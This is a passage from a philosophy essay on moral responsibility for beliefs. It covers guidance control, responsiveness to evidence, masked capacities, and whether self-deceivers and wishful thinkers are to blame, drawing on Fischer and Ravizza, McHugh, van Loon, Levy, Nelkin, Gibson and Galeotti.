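Whether Martin deserves any blame seems to depend partly on whether he could have taken in the test results. Some philosophers think that this kind of ability makes people responsible for their beliefs. They agree with Hieronymi and Smith that a person can be responsible for a belief without having chosen it. But they think the person must be able to respond to evidence, and that it isn't enough for the belief to be part of how the person sees the world. The idea comes from a theory of responsibility for actions.

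### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out that theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It relies on a distinction between two kinds of control, which Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. People have regulative control over an action if they could have chosen and done something else. They have guidance control if the action comes from a mechanism that is their own and moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

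Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control. Suppose a man deliberates and decides to steal a wallet. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him steal it if he had begun to waver. He could not have done otherwise, but the device did nothing, and he seems as guilty as any other thief. To find out whether he had guidance control, we leave the device out and ask what the same kind of deliberation would have led him to do in other situations, for instance if a policeman had been watching.

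The mechanism is the man's own if he sees himself as the source of what he does and as a fair target for other people's reactions, and has good evidence for seeing himself this way. An implant that took over his behaviour without his knowledge would not be his own mechanism.

Responsiveness has two parts, receptivity and reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state the conditions roughly as follows:

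- **Regular receptivity:** there are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern.
- **Weak reactivity:** there is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

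Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would normally recognize that $5 million was too much. If they could recognize this but could not recognize that $6 million was also too much, their pattern of recognition would make no sense. They would then not be regularly receptive to reasons, and would not be responsible for buying the ticket.

The standard for reacting to reasons is much lower than the standard for recognizing them, because Fischer and Ravizza think that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many critics reject this. Mele's example is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, although he would run out if the house were on fire. The theory implies that Fred is responsible for staying in, which Mele finds hard to accept. Fischer is open to changing the theory so that extreme situations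 like the fire no longer count, but admits that the line may be hard to draw.

### McHugh's version for belief

In *Attitudinal Control*, McHugh applies the theory to belief. He argues that we can hold someone to a norm only if the norm can guide them. Dogs can be loyal, but no moral norm requires them to be, because they cannot respond to moral norms. Norms guide people through reasons, and the reasons that matter for belief are mainly evidence. McHugh therefore thinks it would be arbitrary to require people to be able to believe something for money, since anyone who believed for that reason would be ignoring the norms in question.

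On his account, a person is responsible for a belief only if it comes from, or persists because of, a mechanism that is their own and that is receptive and reactive to evidence. His examples of mechanisms are perception, memory and reasoning. The two requirements are:

- **Receptivity:** in an appropriate range of situations where the mechanism operates and the evidence varies, the person recognises the evidence, or at least has a comprehensible view of it.
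- **Reactivity:** in an appropriate range of those situations, the person forms the attitude that they take the evidence to call for.

van Loon (2018), in *Responsibility for Self-Deception*, illustrates these requirements with a teapot. She believes that the pot on her desk contains Earl Grey. She is receptive if, were it full of Lapsang Souchong, she would recognise the smoky smell as evidence against her belief. She is reactive if she would then stop believing that it was Earl Grey. If she smelled the smoke and thought nothing of it, she would fail to be receptive. If she thought, "That smells like Lapsang", and went on believing that the pot contained Earl Grey, she would fail to be reactive. The pot may in fact be full of Earl Grey, because the test concerns what she would do if the evidence were different.

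McHugh uses the two requirements to explain why people are not responsible for some beliefs. Someone with a paranoid delusion is not receptive, because they cannot recognise the evidence against it. Someone who sincerely rejects a prejudice but still holds it implicitly recognises the evidence but is not reactive, because the belief does not change in response. McHugh thinks people with such a prejudice may have to take steps to get rid of it, but are not responsible for it in the ordinary way.

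McHugh also rejects the idea that people are responsible for whatever reflects their character. If a brain injury leaves a woman unable to care about other people's suffering, we can judge her a bad person, but in his view she is not responsible for her indifference. But McHugh says that people can be responsible for a belief that comes from wishful thinking, provided there are situations in which they would refuse to believe what wishful thinking suggested.

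### Why resistance seems to excuse

On this theory, people are not responsible for beliefs that no evidence could change, which is awkward because people usually blame someone more for refusing to listen. The applicant who misread a polite email but gave up hope when the rejection arrived was clearly responsive to evidence. The case for calling a person responsive weakens as their mind becomes harder to change. It is weaker for a father who would accept that his daughter is ill only after a fourth specialist said so, and it disappears for a father whom no evidence could ever convince.

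It may be right to excuse that father. If he couldn't respond to any evidence, something has gone badly wrong with him, and his wife might well pity him more than she blames him. But very few resistant believers are known to be like this. Many people in the conspiracy experiments had held their theories firmly and still became less confident after a short conversation. When someone never changes their mind, an observer can't tell whether they are unable to respond to evidence or able but not doing so, and the theory excuses them only if they are unable.

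### Annie and Alvy

van Loon argues that self-deceived people are always responsive to evidence, because self-deception itself requires it. In her example, Annie wishes she were still in love with Alvy. She often has knots in her stomach when he is near. They come from anxiety, but she takes them as a sign of love. She ignores the fact that she has lost interest in what he does and avoids touching him. She believes that she still loves him, and she is wrong.

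The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mechanism behind Annie's belief is her manipulation of the evidence, in any of the four ways that Mele describes.
2. If the evidence were different, she would manipulate it differently. If she had no knots in her stomach, she would not count their absence against her love. If she had a panic attack, she would think instead about how much she enjoyed the last lobster Alvy cooked.
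3. She could not adapt in this way without being able to recognise what the evidence supports, so she is receptive.
4. She also reacts to unwelcome evidence, because it leads her to find a way of keeping her belief. So she is reactive.
5. Her belief therefore meets a necessary condition for responsibility.

van Loon does not conclude that Annie must be responsible, since there may be other conditions, although she finds it plausible that responsiveness is enough.

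The argument draws on something familiar about self-deception. Annie might avoid opening her journal and look at holiday photographs instead. If she had no idea what was in the journal, it would be odd for her to avoid that book in particular. But the third step goes further than Mele's account does. Mele thinks that a wish can bias people through ordinary habits of thought, such as looking for cases that confirm an idea. If Annie starts by testing the idea that she is still in love, she may remember the lobster and never think about her lost interest in Alvy. Something in her mind is then sensitive to what would hurt her, but she has not recognised any evidence. (A hand pulls back from a hot stove before its owner has felt the heat.)

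The fourth step conflicts with McHugh's requirement that people form the attitude they think the evidence calls for. Van Loon admits that Annie reacts "contrarily" to evidence against her belief, and calls this vicious, but thinks it shows that Annie has the capacity to react and misuses it.

This reply doesn't seem to work, because Annie fails one of McHugh's requirements however she interprets the knots. If she sincerely takes them as a sign of love, her belief fits what she takes her evidence to show, but she has failed to recognise evidence against it. If she recognises that they are a sign of anxiety and still believes in her love, she has failed to form the attitude she thinks the evidence calls for. Someone who smelled smoke coming from the teapot and became surer that it held Earl Grey would be reacting to the smell, but hardly anyone would say she was responding to the evidence.

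The argument also seems to apply to people with paranoid delusions. McHugh describes them as explaining away the evidence against their delusions, or perversely interpreting it as support, which takes at least as much ingenuity as Annie shows. If such ingenuity made her responsive to evidence, it would make them responsive too, but van Loon agrees with McHugh that they are not.

van Loon's conclusion may still be true of Annie, for a simpler reason. In the argument, Annie keeps her belief however the evidence varies. A real person in her position would probably not. She might admit the truth if she fell in love with someone else, or if an old friend asked her about Alvy on a quiet evening. McHugh's condition for wishful thinking requires situations like these, in which she would stop believing. Her skill at avoiding bad news suggests that such situations exist, since people rarely take trouble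 to avoid evidence that could not affect them. But her responsibility would depend on her ability to give up the belief, and not on her skill in protecting it.

### Capacities that something masks

In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores argues that anyone who believes something has the capacity to rationally update that belief in response to evidence about it. Flores calls this the Evidence-Responsiveness Constraint and applies it to all beliefs, including very resistant ones.

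Flores's argument starts from what people need the concept of belief for. If we say that a neighbour believes the bridge is closed, we tell others that evidence about the bridge is a suitable way to try to change her mind. Flores concludes that, for this to be so, the neighbour must have a capacity to respond rationally to evidence, which makes evidence worth offering but doesn't guarantee that it will persuade her. The mere possibility that she might change her mind through some freak accident would not be enough. Requiring that anyone could easily persuade her at any time would be too strict, because many ordinary beliefs don't meet that standard.

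A capacity can be present even when something stops it from working. A fragile glass wrapped in thick padding will not break if it falls, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the padding masks its fragility. Flores thinks distraction, social pressure or the desire to keep a belief can mask the capacity to respond to evidence in the same way. Masks can be mental, such as motives and emotions, or come from a person's circumstances, including the company they keep. Flores argues that even clinical delusions involve masked capacities, and examines more ordinary resistance in another paper, "Resistant Beliefs, Responsive Believers".

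The constraint excludes imaginings. Someone grading papers at home can daydream about being on a tropical holiday while still believing that they are at home. The daydream continues even though everything they see is evidence that they are at home and nothing masks their capacity to respond to it. On Flores's view, the daydream is not a belief, because it would persist even under ideal conditions for responding to evidence.

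In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton similarly holds that a mental state is a belief only if the person is capable of rationally revising it when strong evidence against it is available. According to Flores, Helton infers this from the claims that people ought to revise their beliefs in light of such evidence and that they ought to do something only if they can.

Flores rejects this argument because some believers are not subject to any "ought". Bees seem to update their mental maps when another bee's dance tells them where to find pollen. Flores takes this to show that bees have the capacity belief requires, but it would be silly to blame a bee for being slow to update. We can make demands of only some believers, even though we can assess any belief by how well it responds to evidence.

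If Flores or Helton is right, a conviction that no evidence could change, even in the best conditions, is not a belief. Flores suggests it might be more like one of the fixed assumptions the visual system uses to interpret what people see. This rules out the most extreme cases of resistant belief by definition, but it does not settle whether anyone is to blame for such a conviction. If Martin's conviction about his daughter turned out to be unchangeable, his wife would have the same reasons for frustration or pity whether or not we called it a belief.

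For questions about blame, it matters more whether real people who resist evidence usually have a masked capacity to respond to it. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for the view that they do. One may worry that we could explain any failure to revise a belief by positing a mask. Flores replies that psychologists can investigate whether the capacity is there. They can identify a likely mask, reduce its influence, and see whether the person then responds better to evidence. But where nobody knows how to remove the mask, it is hard to tell a masked capacity from a missing one.

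### Testing the mechanism or the person

On both Fischer and Ravizza's theory and McHugh's, responsibility depends on whether a mechanism is responsive, so the verdict depends on how we describe the mechanism. Suppose that Martin accepts nearly all medical results about other people. Two years ago he also accepted bad news about his own heart, after a week of disbelief. But he has explained away every result about his daughter. The table gives three accurate descriptions of the mechanism operating when he read her report.

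| Description of the mechanism | What Martin does when it operates | Is it responsive to evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about medical results | Accepts nearly all of them | Yes |
| Reasoning about results that frighten him | Accepted the news about his heart but rejects the news about his daughter | To some extent |
| Biased weighing of results about his daughter | Rejects all of them | No |

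Almost any sane adult counts as responsive under the broadest description, even if fear has completely blocked their thinking on one subject. The narrowest description includes only the occasions when Martin fails, so he is unresponsive almost by definition. Descriptions that narrow could excuse anyone for any irrational belief. Theories that define justified belief by the reliability of the process behind it face a similar difficulty, which epistemologists call the generality problem.

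Fischer and Ravizza admit that they "do not have any general way of specifying" when two mechanisms are of the same kind. They rely on cases that seem clear, such as the difference between ordinary practical reasoning and choices that come from hypnosis, subliminal advertising or electronic interference with the brain. Motivated belief is less clear. Martin's fear distorts his reasoning, but the fear is his own, and he is still reasoning. Psychology may not settle the matter either. According to *Belief*, an account of how the mind produces beliefs, some of the mechanisms are rational and others irrational.

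van Loon considers describing Annie's mechanism simply as reasoning, memory and perception, without her wish. She rejects this because we would then be looking at situations in which Annie has no bias, and so would be assessing ordinary beliefs as well as self-deceptive ones. She chooses the manipulation of evidence instead, and lets its form vary from one situation to another, just as a person might see with glasses in one situation and by squinting in another. This choice creates much of the difficulty for her argument. If the mechanism always manipulates the evidence in favour of Annie's love, there is no situation in which it leads her to give up the belief. Had van Loon described the mechanism as reasoning, Annie would have passed easily.

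Another approach is to ask whether the person is responsive, without identifying a mechanism. As van Loon notes, Dana Nelkin takes this approach to self-deception. Susan Wolf's *Freedom within Reason* (1990) also concerns what the person can do. According to Fischer and Ravizza's (1992) review, Wolf's first condition for being a responsible agent is control over one's behaviour. Wolf also requires the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. For belief, the corresponding question would be whether Martin himself could have recognised what the tests showed and believed it.

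The thief with the device in his brain seems to be a problem for this approach, because he could not have done otherwise. Carl Ginet replies that we should consider the person as he actually was, with the device inactive. Considered that way, the thief could respond to reasons. Fischer finds the suggestion attractive but thinks the old problem may return, because we now have to say what belongs to "the agent as he actually was". Martin was clearly able to accept the results if this includes only his intelligence and knowledge of medicine, but he may have been unable to if it also includes his fear at its worst.

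Todd and Tognazzini's example of Tony shows a further advantage of the test of the person. Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He understands that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot see this person's pain as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect receptivity, so their theory seems to make Tony responsible for the slap, although he could not see what was wrong with it. They could reply that his pattern of recognition makes no sense and that his mechanism is therefore not receptive. But then he would not be responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, either, even though he knows that her pain matters.

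Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, to be responsible, a person must at least be able to recognise the actual reason against what they are doing, and that general good sense is not enough. This matters for motivated belief because many people who deceive themselves are sensible about almost everything else.

One might argue from similar cases that Martin has this more specific ability. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a friend who sees why he should not have broken a promise to Jim but says that he cannot see why he should have kept one to Jill. We would suspect him of being obstinate. Similarly, Martin can read other children's test results, so perhaps he can read his daughter's too. The argument has some force, but the cases differ in a relevant way, because other children's results don't terrify him. It also can't show that someone who is blind to a whole type of evidence has the ability. Walter,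 for example, may never have taken any woman's success as evidence that women can be good surgeons.

### A fair chance to use the capacity

If Flores is right that bees have the capacity to respond to evidence, then having that capacity in masked form cannot be enough for blame. Flores accepts that responsibility requires more, and mentions McHugh's requirement that the person, and not just some process inside them, recognises reasons. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit require the ability to regulate one's own beliefs flexibly in response to evidence. Rettler (2017, *In defense of doxastic blame*) argues that people must be able to appreciate reasons as well as be sensitive to them, and must also have a capacity for reflection that influences what they believe. These conditions exclude bees and small children, but they do not settle whether an adult is to blame, because the more sophisticated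 capacities can be masked too.

The clerk who misread the date of the sailing had all the abilities he needed to respond to the evidence. Three nights without sleep masked those abilities, meaning that he couldn't use them properly, and most people would excuse him. Suppose that pride has a similar effect on Walter, who would have to admit that he has been unfair to his colleagues for thirty years if he followed the evidence. Few people would accept his pride as an excuse. So whether a mask excuses someone must depend on more than its interference with their thinking.

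Part of the difference between the masks may be that Walter's pride shows he cares more about having been right than about being fair, while exhaustion shows nothing about what the clerk cares about. Smith could give this explanation, because it connects the failure with the person's own judgements. However, it does not explain why we would be more forgiving towards an equally proud surgeon who had worked with a skilled woman for only a week. Walter has had far more opportunity to overcome his pride.

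Fischer suggests something similar for actions. He is inclined to think that people are blameworthy when they fail to do what they have sufficient moral reason to do, but adds that perhaps it must also have been reasonable to expect them to recognise the reason. Applied to belief, this would mean that blame requires both the capacity and a fair chance to use it. Whether the chance was fair would depend on how clear the evidence was, how much time the person had to think, how hard it would have been to overcome the mask, and whether anything could have alerted them to the possibility that they were being unfair. The conspiracy experiments show why the chance matters separately from the capacity. Many participants could revise their beliefs when someone patiently answered their reasons, but a person who has met only mockery or flat denial has had much less chance to do so.

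We can accept this condition without returning to Peels's view, because drawing a conclusion is not a further step of inquiry. If Martin is calm, has the results in front of him, and is able to accept what they show, he can be to blame simply for not accepting it.

Whether he is to blame depends partly on how calm he really was. On the day the letter came, fear may have made it impossible for him to think clearly, and it would be harsh to blame him for not believing it by the evening. Two months later, he has seen a second specialist, and his wife has gone through the results with him. If the fear returned at full strength each time, he had no real chance to accept the results, and he has an excuse. But he also keeps every appointment in case he is mistaken, which he would have no reason to do if he were completely unable to take the results seriously. This suggests that he has responded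 to some of the evidence, and that on his better days he may be able to believe the results.

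## Self-deception and wishful belief

Martin knows that he wants his daughter to be well, but he may not know that this is why he rejects her test results. If he is deceiving himself on purpose, it is easy to say what he has done wrong but hard to see how he managed it. It is easier to explain how his wish could bias his thinking without his noticing, but then it is much less clear what he is to blame for.

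### Lying to oneself

On the traditional view, self-deceivers deceive themselves in the way that liars deceive other people. In *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, Nelkin (2012) quotes Raphael Demos, who argued in 1960 that self-deceivers deserve blame because they know the truth while they mislead themselves.

Mele finds two difficulties in this model. Philosophers call them the static paradox (believing and disbelieving the same thing) and the dynamic paradox (falling for a plan one knows about), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains.

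Philosophers who still think self-deception is intentional usually separate the deceiver from the deceived. Some separate them in time. For example, an official destroys the records of her crimes and forges innocent diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she trusts the diary and sincerely believes she was not involved. She is easy to blame because she knew what she was doing when she forged the diary. But most self-deception is quicker. In one of Mele's examples, a philosopher goes on thinking her article is excellent while she reads a rejection letter full of accurate criticisms.

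Other philosophers explain self-deception by dividing the mind, so that one part knows the truth and hides it from another. Donald Davidson thought the division required only a boundary between conflicting beliefs, while others describe parts with their own intentions. A strong division explains how the deception is possible, but it makes it harder to explain why the person is to blame. Gibson reports the worry that if the conscious person is the part that gets deceived, she is the victim and another part of her mind is the culprit.

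Motivational accounts such as Mele's avoid both paradoxes. On these accounts, the self-deceiver has no plan to deceive and need not ever know the truth, because a wish alone can bias their thinking. But this also removes Demos's reason for blaming the self-deceiver.

A motivational account also brings self-deception closer to wishful thinking. Someone who thinks that self-deception is intentional can distinguish it from wishful thinking by saying that wishful thinking is not. On a motivational account, the difference has to lie elsewhere, for instance in the strength of the evidence against the belief. The applicant who took a polite email as a sign of a job offer and Martin are both biased by a wish they did not choose. But the applicant was thinking wishfully, with little evidence either way, while Martin believes despite strong evidence to the contrary.

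### Levy's two conditions

In "Self-Deception and Moral Responsibility" (2004), Neil Levy argued that philosophers who accept a motivational account should stop assuming that self-deceivers are to blame. He thinks that self-deception, on such an account, is simply an intellectual error. DeWeese-Boyd and Nelkin both discuss his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a self-deceptive belief only if we could reasonably expect them to resist the bias behind it.
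2. We can expect this only if they are aware, or should be aware, that bias might be affecting that belief.
3. People have reason to look out for bias only when a matter is important and they are in some doubt about it.
4. Successful self-deceivers are not in doubt, and a motivational account gives us no reason to think that they had doubts earlier and suppressed them.
5. So self-deceivers are rarely to blame.

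The third step contains what DeWeese-Boyd calls the importance condition and the doubt condition. Suppose a father wonders whether his son's school is doing the boy any good. Changing schools would be difficult and expensive, so he would like to think the school is helping. Because the question matters and he is unsure of the answer, he has a reason to examine the evidence with special care. If he had no doubts about the school, he would not think to do this.

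Levy argues that a subject's importance does not by itself oblige someone to examine arguments about it. He gives the example of a Holocaust scholar, who has no obligation to study the arguments of people who call the Holocaust a hoax. Nelkin answers that this is true only if the scholar has already dealt with arguments of that general kind. If Nelkin is right, the example shows that people may stop checking what they have already checked properly, which does little to excuse self-deceivers who have never checked their beliefs that way.

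The fourth step is also open to question, because people can believe something and still doubt it. Nelkin, for example, believes that she and her spouse made the right decision about how much television their young children could watch, but she has some doubt. Mele's fuller account, which he completed after Levy's article, describes self-deceivers who consciously think there is a significant chance that they are wrong, and who therefore have the doubt that Levy requires. Mele offers his conditions only as sufficient, so there may be self-deceivers without any doubt, but it is less clear that they are typical. Martin, who keeps his daughter's appointments in case he is mistaken, would probably meet both of Levy's conditions.

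### Alberta and the factory

DeWeese-Boyd grants that many self-deceivers have no doubts, but denies that this excuses them. He illustrates Levy's conditions with Alberta, who must choose a factory to make her company's clothes. She believes the one she picks does not use slave labour, although she has, or could easily get, evidence that it does. The factory is by far the cheapest, and her wish to maximise profits biases how she treats that evidence. She condemns slavery, and company policy forbids it. It never occurs to her that there might be a problem.

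On Levy's view, Alberta has an excuse. She does not doubt her belief, and she may not consider the question important, because if the factory has no slaves, the choice is an ordinary commercial one. This result is uncomfortable because the bias that produced her belief also removed the doubt that would have made her responsible for it, so deceiving herself more completely gives her a better excuse.

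Clifford's shipowner had doubts about his ship and worked to get rid of them. To test whether doubt matters to blame, DeWeese-Boyd bases his argument on a second shipowner, who knows the same facts about the ship's age and repairs and is just as reluctant to pay for an overhaul, but never worries about the ship. If blame required doubt, he would be blameless when the emigrants drowned. In terms DeWeese-Boyd takes from Ronald Milo, the first owner's negligence is wilful, because he suspects that something is wrong and avoids finding out. The second owner's is inadvertent, because he does not think carefully enough about what he is doing, and the same seems true of Alberta.

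DeWeese-Boyd has to show that such people could have taken more care and that they had an obligation to. To show that they could have, he relies on Mele's idea that people demand more or less evidence depending on which mistake they are more anxious to avoid. If the second shipowner had thought that a wreck would ruin him, or send him to hell, he would probably have checked the ship's condition. DeWeese-Boyd concludes that the shipowner was able to respond to reasons for taking care.

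The objection to van Loon's argument about Annie also applies here. A bias that weakens when the stakes change is sensitive to something, but this does not show that the person recognises a reason. There is simpler evidence about Alberta. A competent buyer checks samples and delivery dates even when she expects them to be fine, and under company policy, Alberta should check for slave labour whether or not she suspects it.

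DeWeese-Boyd cites Elizabeth Linehan, who argues that the duty to avoid serious harm sometimes requires people to find things out, and that this duty becomes stricter as the possible harm increases. It applies even when people feel certain. For example, DeWeese-Boyd double-checks students' grades even when certain of having entered them correctly, because past experience shows that this is necessary.

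Levy's condition depends on what counts as doubt. DeWeese-Boyd would say that someone seriously doubts a claim only if they think it less than 50% likely to be true. Suppose Alberta is 95% sure that the factory is free of slave labour. She has no serious doubt in this sense, but she still allows a one in twenty chance that slaves will make her company's clothes, which is a very good reason to send an inspector. If doubt means anything short of complete certainty, Alberta has some, and so do most self-deceivers. Levy's condition is therefore either unnecessary for blame or so easy to meet that it excuses very few people. It is most plausible for someone who is practically certain, but even that person may know that others have been just as certain and wrong.

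Milo thinks adults should also learn what tends to distort their judgement, such as greed, ambition or anger, and that they can be to blame if they have not learned it. Alberta ought to know that buyers are tempted not to question a supplier that is much cheaper than the rest. Odoj's Gregory had a similar warning, since he could have noticed that he demanded scientific studies only about chicken. Both could have seen a reason to be careful without doubting their beliefs.

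DeWeese-Boyd limits the conclusion to self-deception that helps someone do wrong. How much blame is appropriate then depends on how serious the wrong is and how much effort avoiding the self-deception would have taken. This limited conclusion covers Alberta and both shipowners, but it gives no reason to blame the philosopher who overrates her rejected article, since she harms nobody.

### Wanting to believe

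Nelkin also accepts that self-deception is usually unintentional, but argues that it involves a particular kind of wish. On her account, a person is self-deceived in believing something if:

1. they believe it because they have treated the evidence in a biased way;
2. a desire to believe it motivates this treatment;
3. the evidence available to them better supports the opposite.

Mele's account of self-deception does not restrict what the wish is about, and Nelkin thinks it therefore covers too many cases. Otis, for example, likes to have an answer to every question. When someone asks him whether the 1991 Braves would have beaten the 1999 Yankees, he concentrates on a few statistics, ignores others, and concludes that the Braves would have won. His reasoning is motivated and biased, but he does not seem self-deceived, because he wanted an opinion, not this one in particular.

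Wanting to believe something differs from wanting it to be true. A nervous person may want to believe that they left the stove on, because the belief will send them back to check, even though they don't want it to be on. Nelkin's appeal to the desire to believe can therefore explain unwelcome self-deceptive beliefs as well as comforting ones.

The account's main advantage for questions of blame is that it implies the bias is easier to guard against. If Martin realised that he wanted to believe his daughter was well, he could see immediately that his belief gave him what he wanted, and he could become suspicious of it without knowing any psychology. By contrast, a man's wish for closer relationships might lead him, through some protective mechanism, to believe that his wife is having an affair. He could know all about this wish without realising that it might be making him jealous.

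Nelkin does not claim that self-deceivers are always aware of the desire, and she thinks people can be to blame without being aware of a risk. Someone who turns on a light is not to blame if, unknown to them, the switch sets off dynamite in a neighbour's kitchen. But a man who tells an offensive joke may be to blame even though he did not realise it would offend, because he should have known. Nelkin thinks self-deceivers are often more like the man who tells the joke.

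Mele objects to the account with a case of two jealous husbands. Jack and John each come to believe falsely that their wives are unfaithful, and they treat very similar evidence in similarly biased ways. Jack wants to believe that his wife is having an affair. John has no such desire, but he wants to avoid falsely believing that his wife is innocent. Mele thinks that if Jack is self-deceived, then John very plausibly is too, so self-deception cannot require a desire to believe. Nelkin replies that self-deception has blurred boundaries and that John is at best a borderline case. John comes close to self-deception because his desire, like Jack's, is about what he believes about his wife's fidelity. Otis's desire has no such connection to his beliefs about the Braves.

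Whether we call John self-deceived makes little difference to how much he is to blame. A man who knows he dreads being fooled has an obvious reason to ask whether he is being too suspicious, so John could have caught his bias about as easily as Jack could have caught his. Blame seems to depend on how easily a person could see the connection between wish and belief, and a desire to believe is only one of the wishes that make it easy to see.

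Even an obvious connection between a wish and a belief does not help someone who cannot recognise the wish. Martin would admit that he wants his daughter to be well. He would find it harder to admit that he wants to believe she is well whether or not she is, and he might sincerely deny having this desire. Nelkin claims only that, other things being equal, it is easier to guard against a desire to believe than against wishes that have no obvious connection with the belief.

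### How much depends on the belief

Nelkin separates three things a self-deceiver might be responsible for: the biased process, the belief it produces, and the consequences of holding it. In one of her examples, a woman wants so much to think well of her son that she does not see that he is abusing his children. She neither reports him nor protects them.

She may be to blame for the process if she should have been on guard against her own wish. Even if she had no reason to suspect that a wish was influencing her, she could still be to blame for the belief, according to Nelkin, because with so much at stake she ought to have examined it, whatever had produced it. The further abuse is a fairly obvious result of her failure to see what was happening, which makes it easier to hold her responsible for the abuse too.

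Nelkin imagines a husband who deceives himself into thinking that his wife is having an affair. When she learns what he believes, she attempts suicide, which he could not have foreseen. On Nelkin's view, the degree of blame depends on the risk he could reasonably have recognised, not on what happened. If the risk had been high and easy to see, he would have been just as blameworthy even if she had never attempted suicide.

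How much a person is to blame also depends on how much harm facing the truth would have done them, and on how hard it would have been. Someone who could not go on living after admitting a spouse's infidelity is in a different position from someone who would only be embarrassed. Difficulty is separate from harm, since a belief can be hard to correct even when little is at stake. The danger to the children gives the grandmother a very strong reason to look, but what she would see is terrible, which makes looking harder. Few people would think that her pain outweighed the children's safety, though it might make them judge her less severely.

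Nelkin then changes the story so that the grandmother has no special wish to think her son innocent, but listens to loud talk radio whenever the family visits, which distracts her from the signs of abuse. Most people would call this culpable negligence. Nelkin asks why a wish should be a better excuse than a radio, when the evidence and the woman's reasoning abilities are the same in both cases. The wish might be a better excuse if it were irresistible, but Nelkin thinks we rarely have evidence of that. And if the grandmother knows how she feels about her son, she has an extra reason to be careful.

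The comparison is a good answer to the claim that self-deception excuses people in general. But if a friend told the two women what was going on, the distracted one would probably turn off the radio and pay attention, while the self-deceived one might explain the warning away. This suggests the truth is harder for her to accept, which counts in her favour. It also means she may go on believing in her son after someone has told her plainly what to look for, and then she can no longer say that nothing prompted her to check.

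### Declining to look further

Gibson suggests that a self-deceptive belief can arise without any intention and that the person then intentionally leaves it alone. Gibson thinks philosophers have misplaced the fault by asking how a person could intentionally acquire such a belief. On Gibson's account, someone is self-deceived if they believe something and intentionally omit to seek, recognise or appreciate available evidence against it, for reasons that come from wanting it to be true, and this omission allows the belief to continue. Gibson offers this as one common route to self-deception, not the only one.

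The first stage can be innocent, because people don't choose to have a wrong answer occur to them, although they can choose whether to check it. In a well-known puzzle of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

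The second stage requires a motive. Suppose a woman has a disease, and the test for it often misses it the first time but is reliable when repeated. Her first result is negative, so she believes she is healthy. At this point she is only misinformed. If she then avoids finding out how reliable the test is because she wants to keep believing she is healthy, Gibson would say she has become self-deceived. Similarly, a detective who settles on a suspect too early may only be making a common mistake in reasoning. She is self-deceived if she fails to see evidence that would clear him because she wants a conviction.

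On this account, the evidence only has to be available, meaning that a reasonably careful look would reveal it. Gibson accepts that this makes the difference between self-deception and wishful thinking a matter of degree. Two people could hold the same belief and neglect to check it for the same reason, yet only one would be self-deceived, because only one had strong evidence available. This may be a sensible way to use the word "self-deception", but it is a poor guide to blame, because if neither person had any idea what they would find, it is hard to see why one should be more blameworthy.

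It is also unclear whether someone can intentionally leave a belief unchecked if they do not suspect it is wrong. Gibson raises a version of this worry. A man on a park bench sees a trolley heading for someone trapped on the track, and beside him is a lever that would divert it. If he does nothing, he is at least partly responsible for the death. He would not be responsible if he had excusably failed to notice both the person and the lever. A self-deceiver who sees no sign of error seems to resemble the man who noticed nothing.

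Gibson replies that people have a duty to manage their beliefs properly, even when this takes effort and the results may be disappointing, so ignorance that results from neglecting this duty does not excuse the self-deceiver. Gibson also does not think that doubt is necessary. A person who has just answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may feel no doubt, but can still decide to do the sum.

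This may show that the self-deceiver is to blame, but it does not show that the omission is intentional. To leave something undone intentionally, a person must at least have thought of doing it. Helen has thought of opening the doctor's letter, because she puts it behind the clock and knows that she could open it. Nobody would say that Alberta intentionally omits to inspect the factory if she has never thought of inspecting it.

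A person can think of a check without suspecting an error. Alberta might consider an inspection and decide against it because inspections are expensive. But then her reason would be the cost, and Gibson requires a reason that comes from wanting the belief to be true. It is hard to see how someone could avoid a check for that reason without thinking that it might turn out badly, since a person who is sure of good news has no reason to be afraid of looking. Helen leaves the letter unopened because she is afraid of what it says, so she must suspect, at least slightly, that her son is ill.

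Gibson says that the person need not compare the comfortable belief with an unpleasant alternative, and may just be "carried along by the pleasant inertia of her current state". This convincingly describes many self-deceivers, but being carried along is not obviously intentional. It seems more accurate to say that Helen's omission is intentional and involves some suspicion, while someone who is carried along without any suspicion is negligent in the way Alberta is. Both may be to blame, but for different failures.

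### Self-deceived governments

Self-deception can do far more damage when those who deceive themselves hold power. In *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers*, Galeotti describes a government that deceives itself into believing that terrorists are about to attack it with nuclear weapons, and launches a preventive war against the country it presumes is sheltering them. Galeotti cites Stephen Holmes, who argues that something like this happened in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If self-deceivers were never responsible, we could say only that such a government had made a mistake, and its motives for believing in the threat would hardly matter.

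Galeotti compares self-deception to the invisible hand in economics, because in both, intentional steps lead to a result that no one intended. An official might ask for one more report on a threat, leave a tiresome sceptic out of a meeting, and spend the afternoon on the most alarming piece of intelligence. Each step is deliberate, but the official is not trying to acquire a false belief.

Galeotti argues that self-deceivers are at no point in control in the way the other accounts require. Wanting one's country to be safe or one's child to be healthy is blameless. The fault lies in how the wish affects the person's thinking, and by then they are confused and under emotional pressure. Galeotti therefore drops the requirement of control and adapts a theory of George Sher's. On this view, a person is responsible for a self-deceptive belief if they had evidence that they were going wrong, failed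 to recognise it, fell below a standard that applied to them, and did all this themselves rather than having it happen to them.

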